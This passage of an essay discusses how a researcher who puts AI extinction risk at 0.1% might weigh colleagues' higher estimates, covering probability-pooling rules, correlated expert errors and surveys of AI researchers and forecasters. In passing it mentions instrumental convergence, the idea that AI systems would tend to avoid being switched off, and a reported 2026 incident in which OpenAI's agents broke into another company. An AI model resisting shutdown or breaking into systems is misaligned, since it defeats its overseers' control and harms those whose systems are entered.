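|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 1.09% | 0.16% |
| 25% | 2.58% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 5.05% | 1.04% |

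She can also work out how much weight she could give her colleague's estimate and still continue her work. Suppose she would continue as long as the pooled estimate stayed below 1%. Under linear pooling, she could give his estimate a weight of at most about 9%, so she would have to trust her own judgement about ten times as much as his. Under log-odds pooling, she could give it up to about 49%, nearly the same weight as her own.

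### Why the rules disagree about small probabilities

On the ordinary scale, 0.1% is almost the same as zero and far from 10%. In log odds, the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%, which is why equal-weight log-odds pooling gives a result near 1%. The researcher's initial confidence therefore affects the result much more under log-odds pooling than under linear pooling. If she had started at one in a million, linear pooling would still take her to 5%, while log-odds pooling would take her to only 0.03%.

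Linear pooling is the right rule if one of the two has read the evidence correctly and she doesn't know which. The weight w is then her probability that he read it correctly. If she thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the correct figure, her probability of catastrophe is 5.05%.

An estimate of 0.1% requires a lot of confidence. If a researcher gives her colleague's reading a 1% chance of being correct, and that reading puts the risk at 10%, that possibility alone contributes 0.1%, which is her whole estimate. So if she still says 0.1% after allowing for her own mistakes, she must think he has less than a 1% chance of being right, which she could hardly think about someone she regards as a peer.

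Log-odds pooling suits a different situation, in which both people hold some evidence and neither has simply made a mistake. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), log odds measure the strength of evidence. If both people started from the same prior, the pooled figure is what an imaginary expert would believe if her evidence were as strong as the average of theirs. It isn't obvious why the evidence should be averaged rather than added. Baccelli and Stewart, in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, identify conditions under which this kind of averaging agrees with full Bayesian reasoning, but they describe them as restrictive.

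*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that averaging log odds lets one unreliable person drag down the estimate for a rare disaster as far as he likes by giving an absurdly small number, because log odds have no lower limit. With linear pooling, which averages the probabilities themselves, he can't lower the estimate much. The essay also argues that if one expert puts a serious event at 1% and another at 0.0000001%, a decision-maker should care far more about the chance that the first has a good reason for the higher number than about the chance that the second has a good reason for the lower one.

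Averages of log odds have often scored better on ordinary forecasting questions. But most of those questions are about politics or economics and settle within months or years, and few involve estimates as far apart as 0.1% and 10%.

Statisticians also test whether a pooling rule gives the same result when people update on new evidence before pooling as when they update afterwards. Suppose both researchers learn of an experimental result and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI development is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. With log-odds pooling at equal weights, they reach 9.5% whether they each update before pooling or pool first and update the pooled number. With linear pooling, they reach 26.8% if they update first and 34.7% if they pool first.

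Log-odds pooling also has a fault, which is that the pooled parts may not add up to the pooled total. Suppose she splits her 0.1% evenly between extinction and disempowerment, while he puts 9% on extinction and 1% on disempowerment. Pooling each outcome separately gives 0.70% and 0.22%, which add up to 0.92%, but pooling their totals gave 1.04%. With linear pooling, the parts always add up to the total. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can pass both tests except one that copies a single person's numbers. Some statisticians reply that a group's pooled opinion needn't behave like one person's beliefs. The example researcher can't use that defence, because the pooled number will be her own belief.

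Dietrich and List conclude in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that linear pooling may be defensible as a procedure, but not as a way of getting at the truth. That seems too harsh when two people have the same evidence and one has probably misread it, which is roughly the researcher's situation. For her, the 5.05% from linear pooling is a more natural result of equal weights than 1.04%, though she may still doubt that her colleague deserves half the weight.

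### Treating a colleague's credence as evidence

Neither average counts agreement as evidence. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 97% confident about a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague to work it out separately. The colleague is 96% confident in the same dosage. Any average of the two figures would slightly lower the doctor's confidence, which should instead rise because two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake.

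*Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) treats a peer's credence like any other piece of evidence. By Bayes' theorem, a researcher whose colleague puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% should multiply her own odds of catastrophe by the chance that he would say 10% if catastrophe were coming, divided by the chance that he would say 10% if it weren't.

They regard this as the correct answer for anyone who has those two numbers, but hardly anyone does. Even with only two propositions and two peers who round their estimates to the nearest tenth, a person would need opinions about more than 300,000 possible combinations. So they offer a shortcut called Upco ("updating on the credences of others"), which in its simplest form multiplies the two people's odds. The doctors' odds are about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, which multiply to 768 to 1, or about 99.9%. According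 to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule in effect adds the other person's evidence to your own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

The simple version gives a strange result when applied to extinction. If a researcher puts the risk at 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) and her colleague puts it at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), multiplying their odds gives 1 to 8,991, a probability of about 0.011%. Her estimate would fall to about a ninth of what it was, even though her colleague's was a hundred times higher than hers.

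This happens because the simple version treats 50% as the neutral answer, which is plainly the wrong starting point for extinction. Any estimate below 50% then counts as evidence against extinction, so a colleague who estimates 10% is treated as someone who looked for danger and mostly failed to find it.

Easwaran and his co-authors deal with this problem using three friends in Southern California who wonder whether Saturday will be sunny. All three know that about 80% of days there are sunny. If one of them says 80%, she has told the others nothing new, and only a departure from 80% suggests that she has seen a forecast. For two people, the corrected rule is

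new odds = her odds × his odds / prior odds

where the prior is the probability both would have had before either looked into the question. Suppose it is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. The result is then (1/999 × 1/9) / (1/99), or about 0.011, which is a probability of about 1.1%. Measured from 1%, his estimate multiplies the odds by 11 and hers divides them by about 10. They nearly cancel, and she ends close to the prior.

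The 1% here is only an illustration, and other priors give very different answers:

| Shared prior | Her new credence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% |
| 5% | 0.21% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 53% |

A lower prior leads to a higher updated estimate, because if sensible people start out thinking extinction is extremely unlikely, an able colleague who has reached 10% must have found strong evidence. At a prior of 0.01%, even her own estimate of 0.1% means that the evidence she has seen so far points towards danger. At a prior of 0.1%, she adopts his 10% outright. Easwaran and colleagues think that is right when two people have agreed on a figure and only one of them then learns more.

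She may object that her colleague is a pessimist who would put 10% on any alarming technology. The rule can allow for this by treating 10% as his neutral answer, which leaves her estimate at 0.1%. But she would need to know how he has judged technologies other than AI.

A more serious difficulty is that Upco assumes the two people have separate evidence. Colleagues in the same field have read many of the same papers and may disagree mainly about what those papers show. For cases like this, Easwaran and his co-authors suggest first pooling people's opinions about what the evidence supports, then working out the probability of the event.

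In a simplified case, a researcher puts the risk of extinction at 0.1%, her colleague puts it at 10%, and their shared evidence supports either no risk or a risk of 12%. Her estimate then gives the 12% reading one chance in 120, and his gives it five chances in six. Multiplying their odds makes the probability of that reading about 4%, which puts the risk at about 0.5% (4% of 12%). But if the higher reading is 20% instead of 12%, his 10% means that he finds the two readings equally likely, and multiplying the odds leaves her estimate at 0.1%. So even when the rule for combining estimates is fixed, the answer depends on how she describes the possibilities.

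### When many colleagues are worried

The assumption that colleagues have separate evidence matters even more when several of them are worried. Suppose a researcher's own estimate is 0.1% and everyone started from a shared prior of 1%. Each colleague who says 10% then multiplies her odds by 11. One such colleague raises her estimate to 1.1%, two to 10.8%, and three to 57%, although none of the three thinks catastrophe likely. That increase would be reasonable if each had found a different reason for concern, but absurd if all three had got their 10% from the same essay.

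Upco can allow for overlap between peers' opinions by giving each peer less than full weight. If five people's opinions carry only as much evidence as three independent ones, each person gets a weight of 3/5, so Upco raises that person's odds to the power of 3/5. Two people who have already talked and settled on a common number get a weight of 1/2 each. The researcher should therefore ask whether her colleague has already adjusted his 10% towards the rest of the field. If he has, and she then updates on the rest of the field herself, she counts the same opinions twice.

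There is a standard formula for how many independent opinions a crowd is worth. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity and their errors all have the same variance v, a measure of how widely errors scatter. Suppose also that any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if one person's error tells you nothing about another's and 1 if everyone errs together. The variance of their average is then v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The average of k independent people would have variance v / k. Setting these equal, as in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), gives

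k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A large survey of AI researchers had 1,489 respondents. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their answers carry about as much information as those of two independent people. If the correlation is 0.1, they carry about as much as those of ten. However many people respond, the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation.

Averaging cancels the mistakes that individuals make on their own, because some people err upwards and others downwards. It does not remove mistakes they share, such as a common assumption about how future systems will learn. In a survey of 1,489 people, if the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of 0.5, the first ten respondents provide as much information as 1.8 independent people, and the other 1,479 add less than 0.2. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information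 from Dependent Sources*, similarly found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. A survey of this size may therefore measure very precisely what AI researchers believe but provide much less information about whether they are right.

*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) contains the same limit for evidence measured in log odds. If all 1,489 respondents said 10% and their errors correlated at 0.5, they should move the example researcher about as far as two independent colleagues would. That would still raise her estimate from a prior of 1% to about 10.8%, provided that her own evidence is separate from theirs.

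Correlation between advisers' errors also makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of panels of 14 advisers, each of whom gives the right answer 70% of the time. If they err independently, all 14 are wrong together about once in twenty million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the model that generates their answers, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5 about once in 66. The advisers are simulated, so these figures don't measure how often AI researchers err together, but they show why a researcher shouldn't be reassured just because all her close colleagues agree with her.

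The formula for k applies to averages, and a majority vote can behave differently. *The Phases of Hierarchy* includes a model in which, with probability r, everyone copies a common answer, and otherwise they all answer independently. In that model, a majority vote keeps becoming more sensitive to the evidence as the group grows, even though k has stopped rising.

Averaging can still help when colleagues share the same errors. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) defines a crowd as wise if combining its judgements gives a smaller expected squared error than picking one member at random. On this measure, a simple average never does worse than a member picked with equal chances, however biased the members are. So if the example researcher has no reason to think she is better than a random colleague, she should expect the average to beat her own estimate. But this is weak guidance for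 small probabilities, because when the disaster doesn't happen, squared error barely distinguishes an estimate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

### Choosing the weights, the prior and the correlation

None of these formulas supplies its own inputs. Neither the researcher nor her colleague has a track record of predicting extinction that could set the weights, and the independence requirement stops her from weighting his estimate by how convincing she finds his case. Elga's test of an unfamiliar question in the same area could give her a rough starting weight, though someone who predicts experiments well can still be bad at predicting extinction.

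The prior is just as hard to settle. Her prior will be very low if she compares AI with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, while her colleague's will be much higher if he compares AI with the arrival of a more capable species, since less capable species have often fared badly in that situation. They may never have shared a prior, in which case the correction has no single number to divide by.

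Measuring the correlation between researchers' errors requires knowing how far each estimate was from the truth. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found experimentally that experience with two quantities and training each somewhat improved people's judgements of how strongly the quantities were correlated. Nobody has experience of researchers' errors about extinction. One could measure how correlated the same researchers' errors are on questions that do get answered, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but their errors about extinction might be more correlated if most of them rely on the same few arguments.

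The researcher can at least choose her inputs before she works out the answer. If she starts out wanting to stay below 1%, she can always choose inputs that give that result, such as a linear weight of 8%, a log-odds weight of 40% or a shared prior of 5%. A colleague who wants to alarm her can just as easily pick a prior of 0.1% and tell her that the answer is 10%.

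## What surveys of AI researchers show

The example researcher knows what a few colleagues think, but they may not be typical of the field. She can use a survey to find out how common their worry is. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group where Katja Grace has led rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

### The latest large survey

Grace's team ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), they emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 in one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). They got 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

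The team asks each respondent one of three questions about extinction or disempowerment, chosen at random. The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause that outcome. Another is how likely human inability to control future AI systems is to cause it, and the third is the general question limited to outcomes within 100 years. Across all three, 1,489 people gave a mean of 18.2%, with 51% putting the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. On the general question alone, the mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from a median of 5% in 2023.

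The median answer doubled from 5% to 10% in little more than a year, but researchers' worry increased by much less than that. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 47% of people who got the general question in 2023 answered 10% or more. If most people answer in round numbers, the median stays at 5% until that share passes one half, and then jumps to 10%. Across the three wordings combined, the share answering 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%, and the mean on the general question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median could double in this way if only a few people in every hundred changed their answers.

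The answers behind both averages also vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. So at least one respondent in twenty answered 0%, and at least one in twenty answered 70% or more. Neither the example researcher's 0.1% nor her colleague's 10% is an outlier in this group.

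A researcher can put the risk of disaster at 10% and still be optimistic about AI overall. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 34% said they would feel most hopeful about humanity's future if AI progress were faster over the next five years, and another 34% preferred slower progress. Researchers who see a substantial risk of disaster may also worry more about other problems. Far more of the 2024 respondents were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (under half). In a separate study that let more than 4,000 researchers name any concern, only 3% put existential risk first.

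### How much the wording matters

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people Grace's team invited to take its survey in 2023. He read the questions and declined. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" point of view, and that asking questions this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

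He has a point about at least one question. Every respondent had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then divide 100% between five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone who doubts that such machines will ever exist has to set that doubt aside to answer. But the three extinction questions don't require this assumption, and respondents gave higher numbers on those.

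The mean answer to this question in 2023 was 9%, against 16.2% on the general extinction question. It should have been the higher of the two, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction or disempowerment, and assuming that the machines exist ought to raise the chance of disaster. The most likely explanation is that people give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% between five outcomes than when they are asked about it alone. This doesn't show which number is closer to what respondents believe, if they had a settled belief at all.

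Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than the general outcome. Yet in 2023, 51% of the people asked about losing control gave a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% of those asked the general question. Different people answered each question, and a four-point gap between groups of this size could be chance. Describing how the disaster happens may also make it easier to imagine.

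Researchers' dates for future progress vary even more with the question's wording. In the 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098 instead. The two events sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues saw an even larger gap in 2023 and say they don't know what accounts for it.

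An experiment on people outside the field found a far bigger effect. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction from AI. Some first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of the other graduates. If AI researchers react in the same way, an estimate of 5% may be little more than the smallest number that came to mind.

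Grace doubts that they do. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, she points out that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She adds that people who have thought a good deal about the subject, and have presumably come across other rare events, give similar or somewhat higher estimates. Her first argument shows why the median can't be a tiny probability rounded up, although she accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% might stand for much smaller fractions. But it doesn't rule out that people who feel unsure say 5% or 10% when they have no number in mind.

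The question's wording gives the example researcher a reason to distrust the exact figures. But it can't explain the whole gap between her estimate and the field's, because every version of the question the team has tried produced a median at least fifty times hers.

### Who answered and who did not

Nine out of ten people invited in December 2024 did not reply. If worried researchers were much more likely to reply than calm ones, the results would exaggerate how worried the field is. Dietterich's refusal shows that this happens in at least some cases. In 2024 the team asked people who had declined the survey for their reasons, and two of the twelve who answered said, among other things, that they expected such research to have bad consequences.

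To reduce the problem, Grace's team wrote to researchers individually, offered payment (typically $50), and described the subject in 2023 only as "the future of AI progress". Most recipients therefore had no obvious way of knowing they would be asked about extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end. Grace calculates that the median answer to the extinction question would still have been 5% if the 5% who dropped out had been the least worried respondents and another 5%, again the least worried, had skipped that question.

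AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of the people who looked at the survey's first pages left before answering. Extinction first came up on the third page, so Grace thinks most of them had left by then. A 10% response rate isn't unusual for a survey sent to 20,000 people, but that only shows that other large surveys have the same weakness.

The team could compare respondents with non-respondents on a few traits. Women answered less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who did their first degree in Asia also answered less often, but they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so including more of them would have raised the figures. These comparisons do not show whether non-respondents hold different opinions about the danger from respondents of the same sex and schooling.

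Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on existential risk, paid for the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Grace says there is little incentive to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. A sceptic could answer that people who choose to run such a survey already think the question important, whoever pays them. The team has published its questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can at least check the analysis.

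The thin coverage of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, matters more for the example researcher, because she works on pretraining and their researchers are the people most like her. These companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey team drew its list, and Portfolio reports that the team thinks their researchers are probably underrepresented. In 2023 the median answer from researchers in industry, like that from researchers in universities, was at least 5%, but "industry" includes thousands of people who have never worked on a frontier model.

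It isn't obvious whether including the missing people would raise or lower the estimate of risk. Frontier laboratories employ many safety researchers who think the danger is real, but they also employ many people who work on making AI systems more capable and may have chosen that work because they think the danger is small.

The answers also predate the incident of summer 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and nearly two years of rapid progress. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 30% found it highly plausible, and another 33% somewhat plausible, that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Only 8% found it not at all plausible. Still, nearly half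 expected AI to have good effects in the long run. A media poll of 103 people can't show whether the larger survey's percentages have changed, but it gives no sign that the worry has gone away.

### The people who had barely thought about it

Grace's best reply to the charge of selection bias comes from a 2023 question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ranged from "very little", with the example "I can't remember thinking about this", to "a great deal", for people with a particular interest in the subject. Among those who chose "very little" or "a little", the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as among all respondents.

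Selection by strong interest can't account for most of the worry among those who answered. People who have hardly ever thought about a danger are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to warn others about it. If activists had produced the 5% median, it should have dropped when Grace looked only at these respondents, but it didn't. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought about the danger "a great deal". Even if all of them put the risk at 10% or more on the general question, excluding them would lower the share of respondents at that level from 47% to about 41%.

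The reply rests on the 2023 data, so it doesn't show that the higher median from December 2024 would pass the same test. It also addresses only selection by prior interest in superintelligence. Respondents who had never thought about superintelligence may still be more anxious about technology in general than colleagues who didn't respond.

Researchers' answers may not reflect expert knowledge of extinction risk. We trust a structural engineer's estimate of the chance that a bridge will fail because she has studied how bridges fail. A machine learning researcher who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines hasn't done comparable work before giving an estimate of 5%. She may know a great deal about training image classifiers, but her estimate could come from that knowledge, from a newspaper, or from a feeling that 1% sounds complacent and 20% sounds alarmist.

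The philosophers' rule that a hasty judge should defer to a careful one applies to the example researcher as much as to an untroubled one. If she has studied the arguments closely, she needn't treat hundreds of survey respondents' first impressions as the considered judgements of hundreds of peers. Recent news may also have influenced the respondents in the same way, in which case their answers count as far fewer independent opinions than their number suggests.

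Such guesses may still have some value. People who work with AI systems every day have some sense of how often the systems behave unexpectedly and how well anyone understands why, and they may use it even if they have never read an essay on extinction. But their knowledge is of present systems, which are far less capable than the ones the question is about.

Setting aside the unreflective answers doesn't help the example researcher, because respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates. She can object that these people are the most likely to have taken up the subject because it already worried them. Grace can therefore answer the charge of selection bias best for the respondents who know least about the question, and least well for those whose judgement should count for most. The survey has no group of people who studied the danger thoroughly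 for reasons unrelated to how worried they were.

### Surveys that asked about other events

Three recent surveys show that the AI Impacts figures and the results from other groups of experts don't all estimate the same thing, although newspapers often list them together as if they did.

| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,489 published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI, with a 100-year limit in one wording | Mean 18.2%; half gave 10% or more |
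| 59 leading figures in AI safety and related fields, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%; mean 34% |
| 272 experts in AI and its governance, late 2025 | Harms such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion lost, by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

The 59 respondents were attending a summit on existential security and had agreed to make their answers public. They were asked about an outcome similar to the one the published researchers had considered, so the two groups can be roughly compared. Their question set a deadline for the outcome, while most of the published researchers' questions didn't, which should have made their estimates lower. Their median was still two and a half times as high, so the real gap between the groups is probably larger.

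MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, a much milder event than extinction. They used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, see how the others reasoned, and may then revise their ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if society carries on as usual. A cyberattack that destroyed $100 billion would count as a catastrophe, though almost everyone alive would survive it. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the definition also included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

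The statement "experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe" does not support the 10% that Grace's respondents gave to extinction or disempowerment, though a reader could easily think it does. The two figures measure different things. Adding up the 18 risks would not give a valid total either, because one disaster might count under several of them. Seeing one another's reasons may have improved the experts' ratings, but it also made those ratings less independent.

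The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for precise predictions and later checks their accuracy. In late spring 2026, according to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr, it asked about a third event: a catastrophe caused by AI that kills at least 10% of the world's population. That would be about 800 million people, roughly 800 times the death toll that counts as catastrophic in the MIT study. This event is far short of extinction, but it also leaves out futures in which people permanently lose power and stay alive, so a person could reasonably give it a higher or a lower probability than the outcome in Grace's survey.

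The institute's panel also judged the danger separately for different speeds of AI progress. Each figure applies only to its own speed, so the overall risk is an average weighted by how likely each speed is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if progress is fast and 1% if it is slow, and thinks fast progress has a one in five chance. Her overall estimate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%, so quoting 10% as the overall risk would more than triple her estimate.

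Even among AI researchers, survey results can vary widely with the question asked. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people who had published at computational linguistics conferences whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed. Nobody knows what probability the 64% who disagreed had in mind. Some may have seen a 5% chance but thought that too small to call plausible, which would have put them in the worried half of Grace's sample.

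### Whether the unworried know less

Severin Field came closest to asking why researchers disagree in his 2025 survey of 111 AI experts. He asked about their familiarity with AI safety concepts, their objections to the field, and their reactions to its arguments. Respondents fell into two clusters, those who saw AI as a tool that humans can control and those who saw it as an agent that humans may not be able to control. The least worried respondents were the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

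Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, for example. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. It is central to many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous.

Worried researchers are inclined to conclude that their colleagues are calm because they haven't read the arguments for danger. If that is right, the example researcher's calm colleagues give her little reassurance, because they don't know those arguments well enough to have answered them. She should also check whether she could explain instrumental convergence well enough for a worried colleague to accept her explanation. If she couldn't, she can't say that she has considered the arguments and rejected them.

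The same pattern would appear if the worry came first and led people to read about the danger. Field surveyed each person only once, so he couldn't tell which came first. To find out, someone would have to record researchers' estimates, randomly assign some of them to study the arguments for and against, and then ask everyone again.

His sample is also small. About one in ten of the people he contacted responded, and few of them worked on safety, so the more worried cluster includes few of the people who know the arguments best. Some respondents who were unfamiliar with safety concepts were still concerned. Most had never heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

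Grace's and Field's results agree on the direction of the connection and differ mainly on its strength. Grace's respondents who had thought more gave somewhat higher estimates, but those who had thought least were no less worried at the median than everyone else. Grace asked how much people had thought about the social impacts of very advanced machines, which someone can do at length without reading any safety research, whereas Field asked whether they recognised particular concepts.

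### Selection among the worried and the unworried

Selection alone could make AI safety specialists more worried than other researchers, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 1,000 people start careers in AI, and that 100 of them find extinction plausible when they first hear of it. If 20 of those 100 go on to study AI safety, along with 9 of the other 900, the safety field has 29 members. In a survey, 69% of these specialists would be worried, compared with 10% of the original 1,000, even if nothing they read had changed anyone's mind.

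Self-selection probably raises many of the highest published figures. The people at the 2026 safety summit had built careers around existential risk. At a public event at Harvard, people who had chosen to come and hear about the subject were asked nearly the same question as Grace's before the event began, and their median answer was between 40% and 60%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists self-selection as a likely reason the median was so far above the researchers' 5%, along with a slightly changed question and two years of AI progress.

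Interviews with laboratory staff have the same problem. In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research began to publish filmed conversations with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the makers admit they found people through their own contacts, that those with something to say were the most likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

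Social pressure may push estimates up further. Someone whose friends, employer and funders all take extinction seriously will find it easier to say 20% than 0.2%, and may come to believe it. A safety researcher who decides the danger is tiny will probably look for other work, and so drop out of later surveys of safety specialists. Over the years this could make a field look increasingly certain even if the evidence stayed the same.

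The example researcher can fairly discount figures from summits, campaigns and self-selected audiences for these reasons, but her colleagues were also selected. If half of the 100 worried people among the 1,000 new researchers refuse to do capabilities research, and none of the others refuse, only about 5% of the remaining 950 are worried. That is about half the original share, although nobody has found a flaw in the case for danger. Her colleagues would then seem to confirm her view because of selection, just as the summit's guests seem to confirm one another's. Her colleagues also face pressure not to voice concern, because anyone who tells the team that its work has a 20% chance of helping to end humanity will have to explain why they are still on it.

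Grace's survey is less exposed to either kind of selection than most alternatives, because her team started from a list of published authors instead of a like-minded community. Few of those authors work full time on safety, and respondents typed their answers without an audience. This is the main reason to give the survey's 10% median more weight than the 25% from the summit, even though people there knew far more about the subject.

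### What follows for a researcher who thinks her work is safe

The surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, contrary to what people used to say. Grace argues that if none of them worried, the public could take comfort from that. She doesn't claim that her respondents are accurate forecasters, and they don't need to be good at estimating probabilities for the surveys to show that they are worried.

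This conclusion can hold even with a low response rate. If the people who ignored the December 2024 invitation were only half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, about 28% of everyone invited would still put it that high. For the share to fall to one in ten, only about one non-respondent in twenty could hold that view, compared with one respondent in two. The invitation didn't mention risk, so it is hard to see why the two groups would differ so much.

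A researcher who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore no longer defend her estimate by saying that serious people in the field agree extinction is nothing to worry about. Her worried colleague can't say that the field agrees with him either, since about half of the respondents put the risk below 10% and most respondents in the 2023 round expected AI to do more good than harm.

The survey is much weaker evidence about the risk itself. To learn from it how dangerous AI is, a researcher would have to judge how differently respondents would have answered if the risk were 10% rather than 0.1%. It is quite possible that they would have given much the same numbers in either case, since most had given the subject at most moderate thought and the systems that would settle the question did not yet exist.

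## What happened when the two sides argued and forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought worried specialists together with more sceptical forecasters, given them weeks or months to argue, and recorded their estimates. Most people who answer a survey, by contrast, spend a few minutes on the question and never hear from anyone who disagrees. The two sides' estimates hardly moved closer together, which suggests that they didn't disagree mainly because they hadn't heard each other's arguments.

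### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first attempt, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. It had 59 questions and 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round of debate and forecasting.

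It is hard to reward people for accurate forecasts about 2100, so the organisers used a method called reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who predicted the others best scored highest. There were also prizes for good written arguments. Participants therefore had some reason both to understand the other side and to try to persuade it.

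These were the median forecasts for AI. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
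| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. But the superforecasters' median was still nearly four times the example researcher's 0.1%, even though her estimate has no deadline and also covers disempowerment.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been carefully weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which is easier to do when nobody will soon prove them wrong. In support of this explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but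 not for near ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The first of those patterns is weak evidence of bias, because anyone who expects the danger to come from future systems would also predict little harm soon and a lot later. The second is stronger evidence, because it suggests that some worried participants mistook their own circle's opinion for the general one.

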